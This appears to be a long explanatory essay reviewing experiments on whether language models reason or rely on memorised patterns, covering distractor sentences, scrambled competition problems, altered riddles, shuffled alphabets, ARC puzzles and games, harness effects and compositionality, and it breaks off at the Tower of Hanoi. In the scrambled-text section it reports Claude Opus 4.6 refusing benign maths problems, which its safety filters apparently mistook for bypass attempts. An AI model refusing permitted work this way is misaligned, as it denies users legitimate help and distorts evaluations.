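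A critic could argue that the models reasonably treated the extra details as relevant, because people usually mention things for a reason and school problems seldom contain a number that students aren't supposed to use. A reader who assumes that the size of the kiwis matters may conclude that the small ones don't count. This is a poor reading of the question about Oliver, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but the extra sentence could be ambiguous in other problems.

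*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this objection. According to the post, Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new extra sentences for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then judged whether each sentence was irrelevant. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant.

On the full set, scores fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. On the sentences that passed the check, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not distinguishable from no loss. The authors infer that the models had reasonably treated ambiguous information as relevant.

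Some of the sentences were clearly right to exclude, such as one stating that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which changes his total. But another excluded sentence stated that the same bags used to contain 8 kilograms each last season, which a careful reader would probably ignore. The check may therefore have removed fair distractions as well as unfair ones. The two judges also often disagreed. Claude Opus passed 36% of the sentences and GPT-5.5 passed 12%, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop disappeared under either judge, which supports the post's conclusion. However, both judges are language models and may tend to find a sentence ambiguous when it would mislead a language model, so human judges would be a better control.

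In the post's tests, GPT-4o, which was in the original 2024 study, did as well as the newer models once the ambiguous sentences were removed. This suggests that the original questions were at fault, at least for the stronger models. The post argues that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models, but its results give little evidence that models have improved.

The original study by Mirzadeh and colleagues offers a reply to the cooperative-reader objection. They showed models eight worked problems with extra sentences and solutions that ignored them, which should have led a cooperative reader to ignore such sentences too. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. They also tried giving models eight solved versions of the question they were about to ask, without the extra sentence. This did not fix the problem for most models, though a few otherwise weaker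 ones improved a lot. Cooperative reading does not easily explain these results, but the details come mainly from small models from 2024 and may not hold for models two years newer.

### The same problem in scrambled text

If new numbers and extra sentences invite so many objections, an experimenter can leave the content of a problem completely alone and change only how it looks on the page. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, did this with problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They applied 13 changes that a simple program can reverse exactly, so the problem and its answer stay the same. The changes fall into four groups:

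- New labels, such as writing "most" for "least" and defining the swap in the text, or adding "not not" before a word.
- Mixing in a second problem by alternating lines, words or single characters from the two.
- Reversing the order of the sentences, the order of the words or the letters within each word.
- Writing the text in a grid, for instance around the edge of a rectangle, in a zigzag, or in a snake that runs down one column and up the next.

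For nearly all of the changes, the researchers explained the rule in the prompt and told the model to recover the original problem before solving it. They tested eight models, including three of the strongest commercial ones from early 2026.

GPT-5.4 lost 3 points of accuracy on average across the changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8. Open-weight reasoning models lost far more, such as 53 points for Nemotron-7B and 47 for Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost 52, but the researchers trace this to refusals. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have ranked Claude with the weakest open models and mistaken its refusals for failures at mathematics.

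The researchers conclude that the reasoning of open-weight models is overfitted to standard text, but these failures may have more to do with reading than with reasoning. All models handled the new labels relatively well, while the open-weight ones did badly on changes that break words into single characters. Those changes also break up the tokens the models normally receive, and tokenization is also why models miscount the letters in "strawberry". Scores also depended on the direction of the text: on the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the snake ran across the rows and 65% when it ran down the columns, and Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1%.

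A simple control would be to ask for the decoded text alone. If a model recovers the problem but fails to solve it, the scrambling has disrupted its reasoning, but if it can't recover the problem, it never had a fair chance to reason about it. Models may also have run out of tokens, because the researchers capped responses at 32,000 and counted any that reached the limit as wrong. On the rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote about 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

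In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues removed the difficulty of reading scrambled text. They gave models several unrelated, unscrambled problems to solve one after another and scored only the last. The earlier problems and the model's own solutions to them act as a very long irrelevant passage. All the open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when it came alone. The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, in some of the models. The middle and later layers of these models still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the finished problems. The researchers infer that old reasoning interferes with new, which is plausible, but they did not alter the attention to see whether accuracy recovered.

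### Familiar puzzles with different answers

None of these changes would catch a model that recognises a famous puzzle and repeats its solution. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, began with 25 well-known logic puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions by hand, each with a different right answer from the original. In one classic puzzle, a man has to measure out 4 litres by pouring water between jugs. In their version, one jug already contains 4 litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything.

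The eleven models tested were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, got only 59.7% of the altered ones right. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and the five open-weight models ranged from 22% (Mistral) to 50% (Qwen).

In one old riddle, a condemned man must choose between three rooms that all sound deadly, and the safe one holds lions that have not eaten for so long that they must be dead. When the researchers changed the wait to three days, a model still answered that the lions would be dead or too weak to hurt him. The model probably drew this conclusion from the original riddle rather than from what is known about lions, an error the researchers call phantom recall.

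Some of their other examples are less convincing. In a standard probability puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random. In the altered version, they all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide and the right answer is 0. Models answered 3/4, the solution to the original, but one wrote that it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". An ant with only one option cannot pick at random, so the wording looks like a mistake that a helpful reader might correct. The researchers tried to reword ambiguous puzzles, but markers had to reject any answer that differed from the official one, even if its explanation was equally plausible. The scores probably overstate the rate of reasoning failures, though it is hard to say by how much.

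Long chains of thought seem to help. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compare o3, which writes one before answering, with GPT-4o, which does not. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, and the reverse happened on 3. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the chain of thought. A prompt that told models to use no memorised solutions, make no assumptions and check their work raised the open-weight models' scores by 5 to 10 points. Since the same models did better with different instructions, part of their weakness lies in performance rather than competence.

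### The Riddle Riddle

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, improved on this design by pairing each puzzle with a nearly identical one and giving both to people as well as models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left in the basket as expected.

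Nine models answered every item ten times. A hundred adults answered six items each, three of each kind. The researchers accepted any logically valid answer, including ones they had not anticipated.

| | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
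| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People and models made opposite mistakes. Looking for a trick caused 91% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles. A test with only the genuine riddles would have made most of these models look much better than people at lateral thinking.

To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them. For each standard deviation by which a model's continuation was closer to the original text, its odds of solving the genuine riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered twin were 24% lower. A general weakness at riddles could not easily produce opposite effects within a pair, so this is good evidence that the models relied partly on recall.

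But a model that can recall a problem can still reason about an altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, but Claude's score fell by 63 points on the altered versions, while Gemini's fell by 10. Gemini could recall the original answers and mostly didn't use them where they no longer applied.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for tricks is sensible because almost every question in the form of a riddle is a riddle. They reply that, whether or not this policy is rational, a model that follows it has not worked out what the question requires. This seems correct for the egg question, where the stated numbers determine the answer. But expecting tricks is compatible with being able to reason, as people's answers to the question about Moses and the Ark show.

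The comparison with people also has a weakness. The researchers excluded the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no remembered answer to mislead them, whereas the models often did. A fairer comparison would test people who have memorized the original riddles, and some of them would presumably give the old answer.

More importantly, the results describe the models' quick answers, because the researchers turned off or did not use extended reasoning and prompted the models for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. *PHANTOM RECALL* included reasoning models, but none released after May 2025. Neither study shows how often the newest reasoning models still recite an old solution after a long chain of thought, which would be the most important comparison.

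Irrelevant sentences seem to do little harm to strong models once the ambiguous ones are removed, and two of the three commercial models tested on scrambled text coped with most of it. But altered riddles still caused large drops in 2026 for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least when the models answered quickly. None of these studies covers the newer models released since.

### Training on the variants

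Once researchers publish a test of this kind, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. The riddle pairs and their answers are now public, so a future model may have memorised the altered versions as well. A template is even more useful for training because it can generate unlimited problems. After training on thousands of phone-call problems, a model may price a new call correctly without being able to derive the formula.

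*GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a program that writes new variants of arithmetic problems on every run. It changes the people and things in a problem, their attributes and the relationships between them, while preserving the original calculation and answer. A model cannot have memorised questions that did not exist when its training ended. But a developer could run the same program to produce training data, and the model might then learn patterns in how the program writes problems.

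Testing a model with both changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't gives some protection against shortcuts. Suppose a developer trains a model on many problems like the one about Oliver's kiwis, and it learns to ignore any sentence about size. The model will then pass GSM-NoOp. An experimenter can detect the shortcut by adding that Oliver threw the five small kiwis away, which changes the right answer to 185.

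## Experiments that move a skill to unfamiliar material

A developer can train a model on any number of variants of one arithmetic problem, but it is harder to prepare the model for a problem that resembles the training data only in structure. Psychologists measure transfer to such problems by teaching people something in one setting and testing them in another.

### The fortress and the tumour

The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published the best-known experiments in 1980. They gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine to full strength only where they meet.

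Some of the students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it has mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive together.

Only about 10% of students solved the tumour puzzle without the story. Roughly 30% solved it after reading the story, and about 75% did when the experimenters also hinted that the story might help. Most students could apply the analogy, but far fewer noticed it for themselves. Most tests of language models resemble the condition with the hint, because the prompt states the new rule and tells the model to use it. Failing to notice an analogy therefore can't alone explain why a model fails such a test.

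Near transfer is success on problems that resemble the practised ones in content and setting, such as a phone tariff with new prices. Far transfer is success on problems that share only a structure with the practised ones, as Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem does with their fortress problem. Researchers have no agreed measure of how far apart two problems are, but Gick and Holyoak at least knew what they had just taught their students.

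### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Holyoak and a colleague claimed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had developed a general ability to reason by analogy. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that GPT-3 scored higher than people on three of four sets of analogy problems and nearly matched them on the fourth. One set used letter strings, with problems such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" The expected answer is pqrt.

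Puzzles like this appear in print and online, so GPT-3 may have been repeating answers from its training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West raised this objection in *Response* (2023). They reasoned that a general ability should not depend on the alphabet, so they invented one and used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did worse on the new problems.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell took the idea further in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &, and gave the problems to people and to several GPT models. Suppose, for example, that the alphabet runs

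a m c d e r g h i j k l b n o p q f s t u v w x y z

which is the usual order with b and m exchanged, and f and r. If cde changes to cdr, what does jkl change to?

1. The letters c and d stay the same, and e becomes r.
2. In this alphabet r comes straight after e, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it.
3. The last letter of jkl is l, and b follows l.

The correct answer is jkb. A solver that answers jkm has used the ordinary alphabet, and one that answers jkr has copied a letter instead of applying the relation.

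People did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse. To check that the models understood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell also asked them which letter was next to a given one, and their accuracy was generally high.

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' problem was counting. Moving two places along a shuffled alphabet requires keeping track of positions, which language models do badly. GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people when it could write and run code, but did as badly as the critics had found when it couldn't.

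This reply turns an explanation for the errors into a prediction and tests it. The models' success at naming a neighbouring letter doesn't refute the explanation, because a whole problem takes several such steps and small errors add up. However, besides counting, code lets the model lay out the problem in stages and look at intermediate results. A narrower test would be to print each letter's position beside it. If the errors disappeared, counting would be the likely cause, and if they remained, Webb's explanation would be less plausible.

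### Familiar skills under unfamiliar rules

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (not the Wu who wrote *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*) applied the same idea to a range of skills. Each of their "counterfactual tasks" takes something a model does well and changes a convention, so that the method stays the same but the training data probably contain far fewer examples of the changed version.

One such task is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 48, the solver adds 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so it writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 84. A model that answers 83 has added in base 10.

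Mitchell describes two more of the tasks in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* In one, GPT-4 had to work out what short programs would print in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In the other, it had to judge whether opening chess moves were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. GPT-4 did much better on the ordinary versions, whether or not the prompt told it to think step by step. It still often did better than chance on the altered ones, so some of the skill transferred.

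An unfamiliar convention may also make a task harder for anyone. A programmer used to counting from 0 would presumably understand the invented language at once and still make some mistakes in it. A better experiment would make the unfamiliar task the easier one, so that difficulty could not explain a lower score on it.

Tom McCoy and colleagues did this with simple ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). The cipher rot-2 moves each letter two places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "ecv", and rot-13 moves each letter thirteen places, which gives "png". Rot-2 takes fewer counting steps, but rot-13 is much more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A model that counts should do better on rot-2, and a model that relies on memory should do better on rot-13.

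GPT-4 did better on rot-13. The researchers' statistical analysis controlled for the text's length, number of tokens and probability. If the choice of cipher made no difference, a decoding gap this large would arise by chance less than once in ten million tries. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not simply applying a general method of shifting letters, and harder arithmetic can't explain the gap.

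A later paper, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), uses shift ciphers to study models that write out their steps. If a model works through the steps but sometimes makes mistakes, its accuracy should fall as the shift gets larger. If it relies on memory, it should do unusually well on the popular shifts of 1, 3 and 13. The paper reports signs of both memorisation and real but error-prone reasoning.

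These results all come from models that predate reasoning models. A long chain of thought lets a model write out an alphabet and count along it, so it should help with these tasks, though this is a prediction. For reasoning models, the main evidence on transfer comes from puzzles made of coloured grids.

### Right grids and wrong rules

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that children have by about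 the age of four, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers.

In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76% of a set of unpublished puzzles at low effort and 88% at high effort. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. A year earlier, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had found that GPT-4 did much worse than people on ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles.

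Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, returned to ConceptARC to find out how reasoning models reach their answers. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers gave the puzzles to three models, either as images or in the usual text form, which uses a digit for each colour. The models were allowed one attempt at each puzzle and a medium amount of reasoning.

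| | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct grids, images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

They also asked each model to state the rule it had used, and compared it with the rule the puzzle's designer intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to rank the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the rarest colours, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

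According to Mitchell's 2025 keynote, when models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the model's rule either didn't fit the examples or fitted them for an unintended reason. With images, by contrast, models often described the intended rule but could not produce the grid, partly because they misjudged its size. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates competence in text and understates it in images.

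The comparison with people needs care because people saw colours and the models saw digits, so only the models could sort the colours by number. People given digits might do the same. The rule a model stated may also not be the one it used. The rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which makes the rules reasonable evidence, but a model could produce a grid first and then a rule to match.

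An experimenter could settle this for rules like Claude's by renumbering the colours. In the row 2, 5, 8, the middle colour is 5, which is also the second smallest number. If the experimenter changes that colour's number to 9, the row becomes 2, 9, 8. The second smallest number is now 8, but the middle colour is 9, so a model that looks for the middle will still be right.

A cruder check is to give the model many new grids for the same rule, because a rule that fits the examples by accident will eventually fail. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 such puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the eight open-weight reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. But every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

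Occasional slips explain part of that difference, because a model has ten chances to make one. But if success were equally likely on every grid, a model that got 63.5% of them right would complete all ten on about 1% of puzzles. So Qwen seems to have a rule that works on every grid for some puzzles, and only a partial solution for many others. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid but 33% on counting puzzles, which fits Webb's suspicion that counting is a weak point. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test commercial models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

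### Games without instructions

By 2026 the static puzzles had become too easy for the best models, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced them with small video games. In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, chooses from a handful of actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

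Players who learn quickly score higher. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the score when it needs fewer actions than the person. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

At launch in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates that the average individual tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

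In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newest model on games that the foundation keeps unpublished. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each frame, controls how much of its earlier work the model can see, and passes its actions to the game.

The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It carries forward only the notes a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own products. For Astra, it also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

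OpenAI had argued for this change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, therefore had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own tests of Astra also suggest that the change raises them.

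The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter and 35.2% on the Standard harness. Its Standard score was lower, at 17.5%, with reasoning set to low. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

It is easy to mix up the two conditions when comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

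### The model and its harness

Whether Astra itself has the capability depends partly on what the harness contributes. A harness can contain part of the solution, such as a maze-searching method that its designers worked out. The score then measures the designers' reasoning as well as the model's. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On one unseen game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the score with the harness stayed at 0%.

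The strategies carried over to one of the two games, even though neither was among the three. The foundation takes this as evidence that such strategies do not carry over to new games, but it is safer to conclude that they transfer unpredictably and that a high score on one game may be due in large part to the harness's designers.

The Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves the model's own work and contains no strategies for the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and we would blame the forgetting rather than a lack of intelligence. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some suitable conditions, and access to its own earlier reasoning looks like a fair condition. The 99.9% score is therefore better evidence of what Astra can do, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing it with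 other developers' models.

Even so, the model has this capability only together with a memory. A network that runs once for each token and retains nothing could not play a long game, so a report of a score should name the whole system that produced it. Similarly, letting GPT-4 run code is fair in a test of whether it grasps an analogy, but not in a test of whether it can solve the problem without help.

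Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, at its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and it considers the result real progress in generalisation. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

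### When the training data is unknown

We can't call Astra's success far transfer without knowing how different the games were from its training data. The foundation tested commercial models on 55 unpublished games designed to differ from the 25 public ones, and it checked that no game was too similar to another. But the public games came out more than five months before Astra's test. In that time OpenAI could have trained the model on generated games of the same kind, and we can't tell from the score whether it did.

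The foundation believes that something like this happened with the older grid puzzles, by accident or design. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training data may include a puzzle very similar to a private one, even though nobody leaked the private one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code ARC uses. This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, though not that it included the answers.

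The same puzzle may test far transfer in one model and near transfer in another, depending on what each was trained on. Failures are easier to interpret. If a model knows the new alphabet but still answers as if the old one applied, its skill has not fully transferred, regardless of its training data.

Publication dates can help show whether a model succeeded on new material. Mitchell reports in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* that Horace He, an undergraduate at Cornell, tried GPT-4 on 20 programming challenges. It solved all ten that were published before its training data ended in 2021 and none of the ten published afterwards. Twenty problems are a small sample, and the later ones may have been harder, but they would have to be much harder for difficulty alone to explain the result. When researchers know the training text, they can measure familiarity directly. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues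 did this for some GPT-style models and found that the models were much better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared often in the text.

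## Experiments that combine steps a model can do singly

A problem can be new to a model even if every part of it is familiar. To tell whether a failure on such a problem comes from combining the parts, researchers need the model's results on each part alone and an estimate of how often mistakes on individual parts would make the final answer wrong.

### Five tests of compositionality

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) argue that no single task can capture compositionality, because the word covers several properties. They propose a separate test for each of five properties.

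| Test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Whether a model can recombine known parts in ways it has not met | A model has met "in front of" only with people, and crates only in questions about weight. Can it work out which of three crates is in front? |
| Productivity | Whether it can handle problems longer than those it has met | After learning from queues of up to five people, can it order ten? |
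| Substitutivity | Whether replacing a part with a synonym leaves the answer unchanged | Does "Amy is ahead of Bob" lead to the same conclusions as "Amy is in front of Bob"? |
| Localism | Whether it works out the smaller parts first and uses only their results | Does it give the same answer to 14 − (2 + 3) as to 14 − 5? |
| Overgeneralisation | Whether it applies a general rule to exceptions | Having met many relations like "taller than", does it conclude that the mother of Cal's mother is Cal's mother? |

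Substitutivity is close to robustness, and systematicity is close to transfer. Localism is not always desirable. Two mathematical truths both hold in all circumstances, but Peter may believe only one of them. A model that replaced each with "something true" would misunderstand sentences about what Peter thinks. In arithmetic, by contrast, only the value of 2 + 3 affects the result of a larger expression that contains it.

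Hupkes and colleagues designed the tests for networks trained on artificial data, as in the earlier SCAN benchmark, so the experimenters knew which combinations the training data contained. An outsider testing a commercial model can usually only make a problem longer or stranger than the examples in the prompt.

### How often a combination should fail

If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, and its errors on them are independent, it should get both right 81% of the time. If the errors always fall on the same questions, its score could be as high as 90%, and if they never do, it would be 80%. Errors on the individual steps therefore cannot fully explain a score below 80%. Either the steps are harder when they appear together, or the model has trouble joining them.

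Joining two results can be a separate step. An experimenter can measure how well a model does this by supplying both results and asking only for the conclusion. If the model is correct 95% of the time, the expected score for the whole problem falls from 81% to about 77%.

For factual questions, Press and colleagues (2023) defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly. For example, a model may know that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and that her mother was Mary Wollstonecraft, but fail to name the mother of *Frankenstein*'s author. To answer directly, it has to retrieve Shelley and then Wollstonecraft within a single forward pass. With a chain of thought, it can write down "Mary Shelley" first and use that to find her mother.

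A gap of this kind can arise because a model answers the single steps inconsistently, even if it can combine them. If it answers each part correctly on only 90% of attempts, it may get both right when asked separately and still miss about 19% of the combined questions. Asking each part several times would reveal this inconsistency. A small gap can also be misleading, because a model might link *Frankenstein* directly to Wollstonecraft without identifying Shelley as the intermediate step.

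In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues argued that models tend to solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of them to solutions in their training data. If so, accuracy should fall as problems get larger, but it would also fall if a model used a sound method and made occasional mistakes. A stronger test is whether a model is more accurate when the specific intermediate steps were common in its training data.

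### Finding the way across a grid

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) applies four of the five tests to language models, omitting localism. A program generates a random walk on a grid, describes each step in a sentence such as "XDT is over XGX" and, by default, shuffles the sentences. The model then has to say which of eight directions leads from one named point to another, so guessing succeeds about one time in eight.

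McPheat and colleagues tested productivity by varying the number of steps between the two points. They gave each model five worked examples and 200 stories of each length.

| Correct answers | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% | 83% | 65% | 52% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 67% | 62% | 34% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98% | 77% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
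| GPT-4o | 99% | 60% | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| o1 | 98% | 65% | 21% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate for more steps, but their scores dropped significantly by 50 steps and approached the guess rate at 100. Claude's results are hard to interpret because the researchers limited its responses to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for a chain of thought.

Errors on single steps cannot explain the fall in scores between one step and two. A model that reads 99% of single sentences correctly should get at least 98% of pairs right if combining them adds no errors. Accumulated single-step errors are an especially poor explanation for DeepSeek-R1's scores, which fell by 32 points at the second step and then by only 6 more up to the sixth.

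Part of the problem may be that some questions are ambiguous. Suppose a model is told that Amy is to the upper left of Bob and Cal is to the left of Bob, and is asked where Amy is relative to Cal. The official answer would be "above", because every step on the grid has the same length. But the prompts McPheat and colleagues print don't include this rule, and without it Amy could be to the upper left of Cal, directly above or to the upper right. If all eight directions are equally likely and the walk never doubles back to its starting point, 24 of the 56 possible two-step walks (43%) are ambiguous in this way.

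This might also explain why o1 did so badly. It often replied that the story did not contain enough information. McPheat and colleagues count these replies as wrong because a logic program finds a unique answer to every story, but that program includes the rule that all steps are equally long. A careful reader could infer the rule from the worked examples, and the better models probably did. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since longer walks are ambiguous more often and DeepSeek-R1 did almost as well on six steps as on two. Still, the benchmark would measure composition much better if the prompt stated the rule.

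In another experiment, models only translated each sentence into a formal statement, and the logic program worked out the answer. GPT-4o then scored about 90% on ten-step stories, compared with 21% when it answered by itself. Its score fell to about 80% at 20 steps, 60% at 50 and 20% at 100. If GPT-4o translated each sentence correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would score 90%, 82%, 61% and 37% at these four lengths, so translation errors are enough to explain the decline up to 50 steps. The logic program supplied both the rule about distances and the arithmetic, so the experiment does not show which of them GPT-4o lacked.

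The test of systematicity replaced the direction words with invented ones, which the prompt introduced by giving the worked examples in both the old and the new words. GPT-4o's score on single steps fell from 99% to 37%, and it scored 14% on two steps, which is close to guessing. McPheat and colleagues conclude that it cannot systematically understand and compose the new words. But a model that gets 37% of single steps right would also get 14% on two steps if its errors were independent, so the two-step score doesn't show a separate problem with composing the words. o4-mini scored 51% on one step and 38% on two, above the 26% expected on the same assumption.

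GPT-4o's 37% is weak evidence too, because the printed examples contradict each other. The word "voure" means "right" in several sentences, but one example pairs it with the six o'clock position, which is "below". Another pairs the words for "below" and "left" with "over". A model could not work out a consistent vocabulary from these examples.

The models did better on tests of substitutivity. Replacing the points' labels with first names, city names or nonsense words made little difference to GPT-4o or o4-mini. Translating the stories into Hindi lowered accuracy on single steps by a few percentage points. In Swedish, however, o4-mini got only 30% of single steps right, compared with 99% in English. Single steps don't require combining anything, so the cause must be the language or the answer format.

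To test for overgeneralisation, the researchers gave GPT-4o worked examples with the sentences in order and then tested it on shuffled stories. They also gave it examples without irrelevant sentences and tested it on stories that had them. Both changes lowered its accuracy, which they took as a sign that it had relied on features of the examples. But scores fell in the same way without any worked examples, so stories with shuffled or irrelevant sentences may just be harder.

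### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about long problems began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed when puzzles passed a certain size. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

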